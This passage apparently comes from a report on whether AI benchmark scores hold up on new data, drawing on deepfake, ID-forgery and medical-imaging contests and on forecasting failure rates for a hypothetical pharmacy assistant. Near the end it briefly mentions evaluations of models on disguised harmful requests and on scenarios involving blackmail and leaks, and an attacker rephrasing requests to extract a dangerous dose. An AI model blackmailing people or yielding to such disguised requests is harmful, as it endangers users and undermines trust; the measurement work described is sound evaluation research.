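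Dolhansky and colleagues report the winners' results separately for the two halves of the hidden test, which allows a fairer comparison. The half with actors closely resembled the public test, so the difference between a model's results on the two halves roughly measures the effect of moving to internet videos.

The contest ranked entries by log loss. A model gives each clip a probability of being fake, and its loss on that clip is

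−ln(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

Lower is better, and a program that always answers 50% has an average loss of 0.693.

| Winner, in final order | Public rank | Loss on actor videos | Loss on internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

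On the internet videos, four of the winners barely beat the program that always answers 50%, and NTechLab did slightly worse than it. If Meta AI counted any probability above 50% as "fake", every mistake had a loss of at least 0.693. Seferbekov's winning model had an average loss of 0.198 on the actor videos, so it would have got at most 29% of them wrong. Since its overall accuracy was 65.18%, it would have got at most about 59% of the internet videos right.

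The detectors could still tell fake videos from genuine ones to some extent. The best had an AUC of 0.734 on internet videos. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video, so guessing would score 0.5. But the models were probably too confident. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1% gets a log loss of 4.6 on that video, nearly seven times the loss for answering 50%.

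The order of the five winners on internet videos was almost the reverse of their order on actor videos. These teams won on their average over both halves of the test, so a winner that was weaker on one half had to be stronger on the other. The reversal therefore doesn't show that a detector has to get worse at one kind of video to get better at the other. Across all submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that detectors that did well on actor videos also tended to do well on internet videos, and that public scores correlated with hidden ones.

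Part of that correlation comes from the easy distinction between detectors that worked and detectors that didn't, since about 40% of submissions had a worse loss than always predicting 50%. But the public leaderboard was also a good shortlist, because all five winners came from its top 37 (the top 2% of entrants). It was a poor guide to which of them would win, partly because their final losses were so close (0.428 for first and 0.437 for fifth).

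A detector's score can also change when the mix of people in the videos changes. Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, rescored the five winners on 4,945 of the hidden videos, labeled for age, gender, skin tone and lighting. All five did worse on people with darker skin. A website where more of the users have dark skin should therefore expect more errors than the contest score suggests, even without new kinds of fakes.

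### Smaller changes in the NTIRE 2026 contest

The NTIRE 2026 deepfake contest tested detectors on still face images that the organisers had blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports 337 participants. The public and private tests had 1,000 images each, all from the same collection of face videos. The private test added one more method of faking and two more kinds of damage.

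The top seven teams lost an average of 3.8 points of AUC (a point is 0.01) between the public and private leaderboards. The winner, ShallowReal, lost 0.5 points, and Hit Virlab, in seventh place, lost 8.0. Luck in the choice of images could easily explain the smallest falls but not the largest. AntInternational had the best public score, 0.923, but lost 5.4 points and came third on the private leaderboard. The two teams just behind it each moved up a place and the other four kept theirs, so the rank correlation between the two leaderboards was 0.89.

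AntInternational's training may help explain its fall. The team had trained its detector on images with salt-and-pepper noise, greyscale conversion and text overlays. The public test happened to include the same type of noise, along with black-and-white filters and a different kind of overlay. The private test added damage that the team may not have prepared for. Hopf and colleagues did not test this explanation. They saw no major change in the ranking, so they did not suspect anyone of tuning to the public test.

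### Unfamiliar video generators in SAFE

The SAFE challenge in 2025 covered videos that AI had generated from scratch or from a starting image. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues) describes an unusually strict design in which entrants got no data. They submitted programs and saw public scores for 6 of the 13 video generators and about half of the 21 sources of real footage, with the names removed.

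The top five teams had a mean AUC of 0.94 on the public generators and 0.84 on the withheld ones. The private leaderboard mixed the two, which made the drop look smaller. On real footage, the mean was 0.89 for both public and withheld sources. Teams had detailed feedback on both the public generators and the public real footage, so if they had mostly been tuning to the leaderboard, a gap would probably have appeared on real footage too. The 10-point drop therefore looks like an effect of the new generators.

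The easiest of all 13 generators was one of the withheld ones, Runway's Gen-4 Turbo, with a score of 0.98. The hardest, at 0.75, was a collection of simulated indoor scenes that looked more like computer graphics than ordinary AI video.

Four of the teams described the synthetic videos they had trained on, and the size of the fall followed the number of generators:

| Team | Generators in training data | AUC, public generators | AUC, withheld generators |
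|---|---|---|---|
| ISPL-Realynx | More than 45 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| GRIP-UNINA | 4 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| DASH | 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| LEmma1727 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Trapeznikov and colleagues emphasise how well DASH did after training on a single generator, and conclude that a model's design matters as much as wide coverage in its training data. An AUC of 0.81 on unfamiliar generators is impressive for such narrow training. But the drops in score suggest that varied training data made performance more stable. A buyer who looked only at the public column would have ranked ISPL-Realynx last of the four. The evidence is thin, because DASH and LEmma1727 came from the same laboratory and used similar methods.

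Variety in one respect didn't always protect a detector from failing in others. On dashcam footage, a withheld source of real video, ISPL-Realynx had an AUC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing, while DASH had 0.95.

Ordinary handling of a video lowered detectors' scores about as much as a new generator did. In a second task, the organisers compressed, resized, blurred or otherwise processed some of the same clips. Compression with H.264, a very common video format, cut the mean AUC from 0.88 to 0.77. Playing a video on a screen and filming the screen cut it to 0.62. The best team's balanced accuracy fell from 0.86 on the first task to 0.74 on the second.

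The detectors would also struggle on a large website, where nearly all videos are real. None worked well at a false alarm rate below 1%. If one upload in 1,000 is synthetic, a detector that catches every synthetic video and has a 1% false alarm rate still wrongly flags about ten real videos for each synthetic one. The contest scores don't reflect this problem because synthetic videos were much more common in the test.

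### From invented identity cards to real ones

DeepID, a 2025 contest on detecting altered identity documents, produced the largest fall in performance. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues describe it in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*. Privacy rules make real documents hard to share, so the team gave entrants mock ID cards with fictional personal details. They then tested the entries on other mock cards and on 20,000 images of real documents, which entrants never saw.

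The team Sunlight had an F1 score of 0.991 on the invented cards and 0.719 on the real documents. UAM-Biometrics moved the other way. It had the lowest score on invented cards among the seven systems that the paper compares, 0.712, and the highest on real documents, 0.788. The other five systems lost between 11 and 25 points. (The paper's text says that every method did worse on real documents, but its results table shows the rise for UAM-Biometrics.)

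New forgery methods explain only part of this decline. The systems also did worse on real documents the organisers had altered with the same programs as the training cards. Korshunov and colleagues attribute this largely to the change from clean images to photographs from hand-held cameras. Another set of forgeries was made with a program the organisers had trained further on the real documents, and no system detected those better than chance.

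The invented cards also contained an accidental clue. Sunlight noticed that the genuine images had a JPEG quality setting of 95 and the forged ones had 75. A detector could score very well by recognising the compression without learning anything about forgery. Sunlight recompressed its training images at random settings, which should have weakened the clue, but its score still fell by 27 points. Incode's models had already trained on about 100,000 images of identity documents, and its score fell by 11.5 points.

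The rise for UAM-Biometrics is weaker evidence than it looks. The contest counted a document as genuine if its score was above 0.5, and most systems, including this one, needed a different cut-off to do well on the invented cards. The system's low result there may reflect the cut-off more than its ability to detect forgeries. F1 also depends on the share of positive cases, as the R-Judge example showed, so a different mix of forged and genuine documents could raise or lower it.

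### Prostate biopsies in the PANDA contest

Medical contests usually start from records of real patients, so their training data are less artificial. In the 2020 PANDA contest on Kaggle, 1,010 teams built software that classifies an image of a prostate biopsy as benign or as one of five grades of cancer. The organisers took the training images from one Dutch and one Swedish centre, and based the final ranking on 545 other biopsies from the same two places. They then ran 15 teams' algorithms on biopsies from the United States and from another institution in Stockholm (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*).

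They measured agreement with specialists by quadratically weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of grades) / (average squared difference if the grades were paired at random)

Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and random pairing gives 0. Confusing benign tissue with the highest grade carries 25 times the penalty of missing by one grade.

| | Training centres | United States | Second Stockholm institution |
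|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 545 | 741 | 330 |
| Mean kappa, 15 algorithms | 0.931 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| Cancers found by a typical algorithm | 99.7% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Benign biopsies it correctly cleared | 92.9% | 75.2% | 84.3% |

Kappa fell by only 7 points, but on the American biopsies the share of benign samples that the typical algorithm called cancer rose from 7% to 25%. The algorithm still found nearly every cancer, but a forecast of unnecessary follow-up based on kappa would have been far too low.

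Differences in how American and European specialists grade probably explain little of the fall. Dutch training grades came from routine hospital reports and Swedish ones from a single specialist, while a panel of six graded the American test set. But when Bulten and colleagues had specialists from each continent grade biopsies from the other, the majority verdicts agreed closely with the local ones (0.939 and 0.943). Agreement also fell by about 6 points on the Stockholm test set, even though the specialist who graded it had also graded the Swedish training images.

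The mix of cases probably accounts for some of the fall in kappa. About 6% of the American biopsies had one of the two highest grades, compared with 18% of the test biopsies from the training centres. When grades are less spread out, random pairing produces smaller differences, so the same mistakes give a lower kappa. The mix of cases can't explain the extra false alarms, because the false alarm rate counts only benign biopsies.

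Bulten and colleagues suspect a combination of differences in the images and a badly placed cut-off for calling a biopsy cancerous. Teams had chosen the cut-off using European biopsies, and it made the algorithms too sensitive elsewhere. The paper suggests adjusting algorithms with a sample from each new hospital.

After the contest, 33 teams volunteered for further testing, and the organisers picked 15 of them, all from the top 30, partly by their scores on the 545 biopsies. Their score of 0.931 therefore includes some good luck, but its confidence interval (0.918 to 0.944) suggests that luck explains only a small part of the fall. The selection is a bigger problem for predicting how an ordinary entry would do elsewhere, because the organisers didn't include any ordinary entries in the further testing.

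On 70 Dutch cases, the algorithms agreed with the specialists much more closely than a group of general pathologists did (0.876 against 0.765). On 237 American cases, a different group of pathologists did about as well as the algorithms (0.820 against 0.828). The algorithms missed fewer cancers there (1.9% against 7.3%), but a typical algorithm correctly cleared only 75% of benign biopsies, compared with 95% for a typical pathologist.

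*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Gleason Grading Algorithms "in the Wild"* (2024) later compared five leading PANDA algorithms and two commercial ones with ten pathologists, using slides crowdsourced from many sources. Agreement between pairs of pathologists ranged from 0.777 to 0.916, and agreement between algorithms and pathologists from 0.617 to 0.900. The commercial algorithms did at least as well as the PANDA ones, so the lowest figures probably come from the PANDA entries. These figures aren't directly comparable with PANDA's, because individual pathologists disagree more than a panel's verdict would suggest. Still, the best algorithms scored within the pathologists' range, and at least one scored well below it.

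### Breast and joint X-rays

The ranking of methods in a breast cancer screening contest barely changed when they were tested on data from another country. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, the DREAM mammography challenge of 2016–17. Teams had to predict from breast X-rays whether a woman would receive a cancer diagnosis within a year. The contest images came from a health provider in Washington state, and entrants submitted programs without seeing the images. The organisers later ran the best 20 methods on 166,578 examinations from Stockholm.

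The methods ranked almost the same in both countries, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The best method in the United States was also the best in Sweden, and its AUC rose from 0.858 to 0.903. Schaffter and colleagues think the Swedish cancers were easier to find because women there went longer between screenings. A smaller share of the Swedish cancers were also at the earliest, non-invasive stage (13% against 29%).

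The entries differed greatly in quality, which made their ranking easier to reproduce. The best of the 31 final entries had an AUC of 0.855 when it used only the latest images, but the median was 0.611, not far above guessing.

The software scored higher in Sweden but was still not good enough to replace a radiologist. When the organisers set the best method to find as many cancers as the first Swedish radiologist to read each scan, it correctly cleared 88% of the women without cancer, compared with 96.7% for the radiologists.

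The order was less stable in a 2020 contest to build software that measures joint damage from rheumatoid arthritis in X-rays of hands and feet. Sun, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) later ran the final entries on 50 sets of lower-quality images from another clinical trial. In *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Develop Machine Learning Models*, they report concordance indices of 0.71 for overall damage, 0.78 for joint narrowing and 0.82 for bone erosion.

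These are easy to misread as rank correlations. A concordance index is roughly the share of pairs that stay in the same order, so 0.5 means no relationship. If no entries tie, subtracting the share of reversed pairs converts the index to Kendall's tau:

tau = 2 × concordance − 1

The three results become 0.42, 0.56 and 0.64. For overall damage, about three pairs in ten changed order, and a team that had not won did best on the new images. With only 50 image sets, some of the changes in order must be noise.

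Sun and colleagues conclude that the algorithms "can be readily applied" to new images. The concordance indices don't support that conclusion by themselves, because they measure only how the algorithms rank, not their error rates.

### Diseases missing from the training set

Data from a new source can also include categories that were absent from a model's training data. Entrants in the ISIC 2019 contest classified close-up images of skin lesions. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, which uses the same data, the training images covered eight diagnostic categories, while the test set of 8,238 images included 2,047 in a ninth category, "unknown".

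*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) found that the top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of images from categories they had not been trained on as malignant. Combalia and colleagues warn that this would lead to many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic. A test limited to the eight categories used in training could not have revealed the problem, however many images it contained.

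Those algorithms are now old, but realistic conditions still limit newer ones. In a June 2026 study by Anriot and colleagues, an AI model did about as well as doctors with 3 to 10 years of experience but did not surpass expert dermatologists (reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 2026).

### What separates small falls from large ones

| Contest | What changed | Change in score | Change in order |
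|---|---|---|---|
| NTIRE 2026 | One more faking method, two more kinds of image damage | AUC down 0.5 to 8 points | Public leader came third |
| SAFE | Seven withheld video generators | Mean AUC down 10 points | Fourth of the top five moved to first |
| DeepID | Real documents instead of invented cards | F1 from 27 points down to 8 up | Last of seven moved to first |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge | Internet videos instead of actors | Winner's log loss up from 0.20 to 0.66 | Public 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th became the top five |
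| PANDA | Other hospitals and laboratories | Mean kappa down 6 to 7 points | Not reported |
| DREAM mammography | Sweden instead of the United States | Winner's AUC up 4.5 points | Almost none |
| Arthritis | Lower-quality images from another trial | Not reported as one figure | 18% to 29% of pairs reversed |
| ISIC 2019 | Untrained disease categories | 47.1% of these images called malignant | Not reported |

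The order for the Deepfake Detection Challenge compares the public test with the whole hidden test. The scores use different scales, so a 7-point fall in kappa isn't necessarily milder than a 10-point fall in AUC. Eight contests are too few to test an explanation properly, but they are evidence against some simple ones.

Geographical distance is a poor predictor of how much a score will drop on unfamiliar data. Mammogram software scored higher on data from across the Atlantic, while PANDA's algorithms lost nearly as much at a second Stockholm institution as they did in the United States. A high score on familiar data doesn't offer much protection either, since the DeepID team that scored 0.991 had the largest drop of all.

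The origin of the training data seems to matter more. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge and DeepID, the organisers made the fakes with a handful of programs. A detector can do well on such data by learning the traces those programs leave, or an incidental feature such as a compression setting, and other people's fakes may lack these clues. The mammograms came from routine screening and the correct answers from biopsies, so the patterns the software learned were more likely to appear in mammograms from another country. PANDA fits this explanation less well, because its images also came from ordinary care, yet its false alarms more than tripled in the United States.

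Variety in the training data probably also helps. The SAFE team that trained on more than 45 generators lost 2 points on new ones, while teams that trained on a single generator lost 14 to 16. Before relying on a score, a buyer could ask how many sources the developer trained on, as well as how many items, because 100,000 clips from one studio may prepare a detector for fewer situations than 10,000 clips from fifty places.

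The pharmacy chain's benchmark is closer to DeepID's invented cards than to the mammograms if its authors wrote all 2,000 questions themselves. The chain could collect real questions from several shops, withhold one shop's questions from the developers, and test the finished assistant on those. Reporting the result for each shop would be more useful than a single average, which can hide a failure like the one on dashcam footage.

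The choice of metric can make a drop in performance look smaller than it will be in use. AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, not whether the product's alarm threshold is well placed. NTIRE, the SAFE comparison of generators and the mammography ranking all used AUC. It can miss failures like the one in PANDA, where the algorithms still found nearly all the cancers but raised many more false alarms. A developer can often correct a badly placed threshold with a modest sample of local cases, but has to check the new threshold on other local cases. A better threshold won't help much when the model can no longer tell the cases apart, as happened with the hardest forgeries in DeepID.

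## Forecasting a score on new data from a score on old data

In the contests on unfamiliar data, score changes ranged from a 27-point fall to a small rise. That range is too wide to forecast how the next system will do. A forecast becomes possible when many systems have scores on the same old data and the same new data. In image recognition, these pairs of scores often lie close to a straight line, so a new system's score on the old data can predict its score on the new data. This pattern does not hold for some kinds of new data, and there is little evidence yet that it holds for safety scores.

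### Rebuilding two famous test sets

ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) and CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in 10 categories) were the standard tests of image recognition for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each. They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran old and recent models on the new sets.

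Every model did worse on the new data, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model stayed first and the 16th moved up to 14th. On ImageNet, the leader dropped to third, but its new accuracy rounded to 72.2%, the same as the new leader's.

Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts:

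new loss − old loss = adaptivity gap + effect of distribution shift + luck of the new items

With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, luck explains at most about 1 point of the drop. The latest models lost the least, even though years of tuning on the old tests should have inflated their scores the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Adaptive overfitting could still have caused an equal drop for every model, which this comparison can't detect. But the main cause was probably distribution shift, even though the team had tried hard to avoid any.

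Accuracy depended heavily on which pictures the team chose. Paid workers had judged whether each picture showed its label, and the team used the share who agreed to build three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the new set matched the original's level of agreement, but 2.1 points higher on the set with the most agreement.

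In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had rated each picture, so some doubtful pictures got high ratings by luck. This happened more often in the new pool, which contained more doubtful pictures than the original ImageNet did. When 40 workers rated each picture again, average agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues were left with about 3.6 of the 11.7 points they had set out to explain.

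The pharmacy chain could make the same mistake when it writes new dosing questions. If it keeps questions that a few pharmacists rate as no harder than the benchmark's, some will still be harder. It should have those questions rated again before it blames the assistant for a higher failure rate.

### The straight line

A line through ordinary percentages can't be right everywhere. The one for CIFAR-10 predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scored below 43% on the old test. The fit is better on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1, and that of 99.9% is about 3.1. The relationship is then

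probit(new accuracy) = slope × probit(old accuracy) + offset

The seven CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues list in their main table follow this closely:

| Model | Old failure rate | New failure rate | Multiple | Fall in probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| Cuda-convnet | 11.5% | 22.5% | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| VGG | 7.0% | 15.1% | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| ResNet | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.3 | 0.47 |
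| Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 10.3% | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| Shake-Shake | 2.9% | 7.0% | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 | 0.45 |

The fall in probit is nearly constant, so the slope is about 1 and the offset about −0.45. The best model lost the fewest percentage points, but its failure rate grew by the largest multiple.

This matters for rare safety failures. With a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5, a failure rate of 5% on old data becomes about 12.6% on new data, 1% becomes 3.4%, and 0.1% becomes 0.5%. These rates rise by factors of 2.5, 3.4 and 4.8. A developer who sees failures double in a weak model and expects them to double in a much safer one will therefore underestimate the safer model's failure rate on new data.

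The last of those forecasts is the least certain, because no CIFAR-10 model in the table had a failure rate below 1.6%. If the evidence fixes the line well at 5% but the slope could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the forecast for the 0.1% system ranges from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each system has a skill s, and each item has a difficulty. The more the skill exceeds the difficulty, the more likely a correct answer. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

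probit(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

Writing this once for each test set and eliminating s gives

slope = √(σ_old² + 1) / √(σ_new² + 1)

offset = (μ_old − μ_new) / √(σ_new² + 1)

If the new items are harder on average but equally varied, the slope is 1 and the offset is negative. This explanation shows that the forecast assumes the same skill determines performance on both test sets, though Recht and colleagues don't present it as the true explanation.

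*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the pattern in more than 3,000 trained models. R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, was 0.995 for 1,060 models on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's settings or training it for longer moved it along the line.

Training on other data sometimes did move a model off the line. In one test, models had to recognise animals in photographs from cameras at new locations. Models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that had not, and the fit was looser for both groups (R² of 0.88 and 0.54). This matters when forecasting a language model's score, because developers train on different data and seldom describe it fully.

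### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where a linear fit could not reliably predict new scores from old ones. In Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer in tissue images, the new data came from another hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the old hospitals' images scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new ones. Even a mathematically simple change could weaken the fit. R² fell to 0.44 when the team added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, but it was 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the pictures.

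One reason for such scatter is underspecification, which means that a training process can produce many models that do equally well on the old data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The small differences in accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

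The same thing happened with a medical model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. Ten copies differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The probabilities from two of the copies were similarly reliable for familiar cameras, but clearly differed in reliability for the new type.

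These results are compatible with the very high R² values, because a line can fit well across models with accuracies from 20% to 80% and still be useless for choosing between two models at 76%. The results also imply that a new version of a product can behave differently on new data even if the developer repeats the same training process and gets the same benchmark score.

Sometimes a better score on old data predicts a worse score on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern on Camelyon17 and, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. It can happen when a model relies on a clue that helps on the old data but leads to errors on the new data, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of object in the old data and another kind in the new. In many of the paper's Camelyon17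 runs, training the final layer for longer raised accuracy on images from the old hospitals and lowered it on images from the new one.

Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the downward trend because they compared too narrow a range of models. The trend disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for ten rounds and plotted them together. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add that errors in the data, combined with irrelevant features that a model can learn to rely on, can be enough to reverse the relationship between scores on old and new data.

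A pharmacy assistant could have this problem if it learned to be careful only when a question had the benchmark's formal wording. More training on such questions would improve its benchmark score while making it less careful with customers. The supplier could catch this by testing each version on a few real customer questions, but would miss it if it chose versions by benchmark score alone.

### Language models and safety scores

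In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model that does well on one kind of unfamiliar data also does well on another. They trained models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on at most 128 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At several points in training, they tested each model on familiar data and on seven unfamiliar datasets. For each unfamiliar dataset, they calculated how far the model's score was above or below what its score on familiar data predicted, then correlated these differences between datasets.

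Scores on two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and no general pattern appeared. The largest OPT model, trained on one dataset, scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing would score 50%. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that handled one shift well will handle another well.

The study is weaker evidence against the line itself. If every score lay on a line except for noise, the remainders would show no pattern either. The study also used small models and covered a single task.

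For safety scores, the closest test is by Wang and colleagues, who found that AgentHarm scores predicted models' resistance to disguised harmful requests fairly well. Their results also show that a very easy test can weaken a forecast. With only one disguise, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't separate those models, and the correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. Averaging over three disguises raised the correlation to 0.72.

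Their other results suggest that a line fitted to last year's models may not predict the scores of new ones. Among the first 21 models, those with more general knowledge tended to score worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (a correlation of −0.45), but this was not true of the 19 that the team added later (+0.07). Before collecting the last 13, the team predicted that the correlation for the whole group would be between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its uncertainty range would exclude the original value. The correlation was −0.16, as predicted, but its uncertainty range was too wide to exclude the original value.

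After the team adjusted for general knowledge, the developer also accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in models' ranks on the blackmail scenarios and more than half on disguised requests. A line fitted to one developer's models may therefore give poor forecasts for another's.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran 26 small language models through five safety test suites and found that the rankings depended on the suite and the model family. None of these three studies tested many models on both a safety test and a shifted version of it, so none provides the slope and offset that a safety forecast needs.

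### Ranking agents by predictive validity

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose changing what leaderboards reward. They would rank AI agents partly by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between ranks on the benchmark and ranks on data outside it. Their evidence comes mostly from AssetOpsBench, the industrial-maintenance benchmark behind the CODS 2025 contest. They suggest three tests:

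- Held-out scenarios. Split the benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of tasks in each part, and compare the rankings.
- Cross-subset transfer. Rank agents on five of the benchmark's six subsets, such as cooling machines, and test the ranking on the sixth, such as hydraulic pumps. Repeat for every subset.
- Altered wording. Rephrase the requests, rename the machines, describe the dates differently or add irrelevant detail. An agent that understood the task should do equally well.

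Patel and colleagues also say what results would support their claim that leaderboard rankings don't transfer. The rank correlation should be below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. In at least 10% of random splits, some of the top three agents should drop out of the top five. Agents with higher averages should tend to be less stable (a correlation above 0.2). The overlap between the new method's top ten and the ordinary top ten (the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either) should be below 0.85. They promise to publish a refutation if these conditions fail.

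Some of the thresholds are too easy to meet. Two top-ten lists with nine agents in common have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, so replacing one agent is enough to meet the overlap threshold. Noise alone can push the rank correlation below 0.85. AssetOpsBench began with 141 scenarios, and at a pass rate of 55%, the standard error on half of them is about 6 points. If agents' true pass rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation between the halves would be about 0.74, even with no shift. The paper says of the random split that "passes are uninformative, failures are damning", but failures may also be uninformative on a benchmark this small.

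The proposed score for an agent is

α × average result − β × variation in its rank across the tests − γ × spread of its results across scenarios

Patel and colleagues have not yet chosen the weights α, β and γ. They ran no new experiments, and they admit that the evidence is too limited to confirm their position. That evidence includes the two CODS 2025 correlations and correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 among six other agent benchmarks. They also cite the ImageNet rebuild as a case where ranks fell under a modest shift, but Recht and colleagues found that the order barely changed.

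The cross-subset test is still a good idea. In one study the paper describes, an agent's pass rate was 84.1% on tasks about bearings and 42.7% on tasks about motors in the same format. The owner of a motor factory could not see that difference from an overall average.

Agents with equal average scores can also differ on individual measures. In another of the studies, a planning model had similar overall scores with and without extended reasoning, but its clarity score was 92% with extended reasoning and 61% without it. Equal overall scores are therefore a poor reason to treat two agents as interchangeable. Still, Patel and colleagues have no data linking any ranking to what happens in a working plant, such as how often operators overrule an agent.

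### Making a forecast, or refusing to

Someone who wants to forecast a failure rate on new data can proceed as follows.

1. Collect other systems that have scores on both the old and the new kind of data, marked by the same rules. A dozen from several developers is a reasonable start.
2. Convert the scores to probits, plot them and fit a line. Then leave out one developer at a time and check how well the rest predict its systems.
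3. Report a prediction interval, a range that should contain the new system's score 95% of the time if it behaves like the others.
4. Give no forecast if the systems in the sample never faced a comparable shift.

For k systems, the interval on the probit scale is

forecast ± t × r × √(1 + 1/k + (x − m)² / S)

In this formula, x is the new system's score on the old data, as a probit, m is the average of the other systems' scores on that data, and S is the sum of those scores' squared distances from m. The systems' typical distance from the line is r, and t is about 2.2 for 12 systems. The last term widens the interval for a system much safer or more dangerous than those in the sample.

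Suppose the pharmacy chain finds 12 older assistants with both benchmark results and failure rates on real customer questions. Their benchmark failure rates run from 1% to 10%, centred on about 4.5%. The line has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5, and the assistants typically lie 0.15 from it. The chain's own assistant has a benchmark failure rate of 1%, so its forecast real rate is 3.4%. If the standard deviation of the older assistants' probits is 0.35, the interval runs from about 1.3% to 7.6%. The real rate has only about a one in nine chance of being below the 2% the chain can tolerate, so the chain shouldn't rely on the benchmark result.

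If a system had no failures on the old test, the forecaster can't use its score directly, because the probit of 100% is infinite. The forecaster can instead start from the highest plausible failure rate, which is about 1.5% after no failures in 200 questions.

Measurements can help in judging whether a shift is comparable. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict deaths after a heart-valve procedure. They trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct patient records from the development data. If the network reconstructs a new patient's record badly, that patient is probably unlike the earlier ones. They then checked the prediction models separately on similar and dissimilar patients. In several settings the models performed well on some groups even though the overall result was poor, and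 in others they performed poorly on some groups even though the overall result was acceptable.

The pharmacy chain could likewise sort customers' questions by their similarity to the benchmark's. If most were unlike anything the 12 older assistants had faced, the chain couldn't rely on the line to forecast a score on them. Even if the wording were similar, the forecast could be wrong, because the right answer to an identical question changes when a regulator lowers a maximum dose.

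Few developers publish safety scores on both old and new data, so refusing to forecast these scores will often be the right decision. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) offers a way to compare models' safety without labelled test data, but it leaves it to the team deploying a model to show that the comparison is valid for its own use.

The chain can then measure the rate directly. If pharmacists check the assistant's answers to 150 randomly chosen customer questions and find no dangerous answers, the chain can be 95% confident that the rate on such questions is below 2%. Checking those answers is less work than collecting results for a dozen other assistants. A fitted line is most useful before release, when a developer has real-world results for its older systems but none for the new one.

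The line is also unreliable if someone who knows the systems chooses the new data. In a mathematical model of distribution shift, Miller and colleagues showed that old and new scores can follow a straight line when the shift is unrelated to the systems being tested, but can depart from it when an adversary chooses the shift with those systems in mind.

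## Allowing for people who try to make the system fail

Somebody who wants a dangerous dose from the pharmacy chain's assistant can keep changing the request until one version works. The assistant's score on the benchmark's 2,000 questions poorly predicts whether this person will succeed, because the score is an average over a fixed list of inputs and an attacker needs only one that works.

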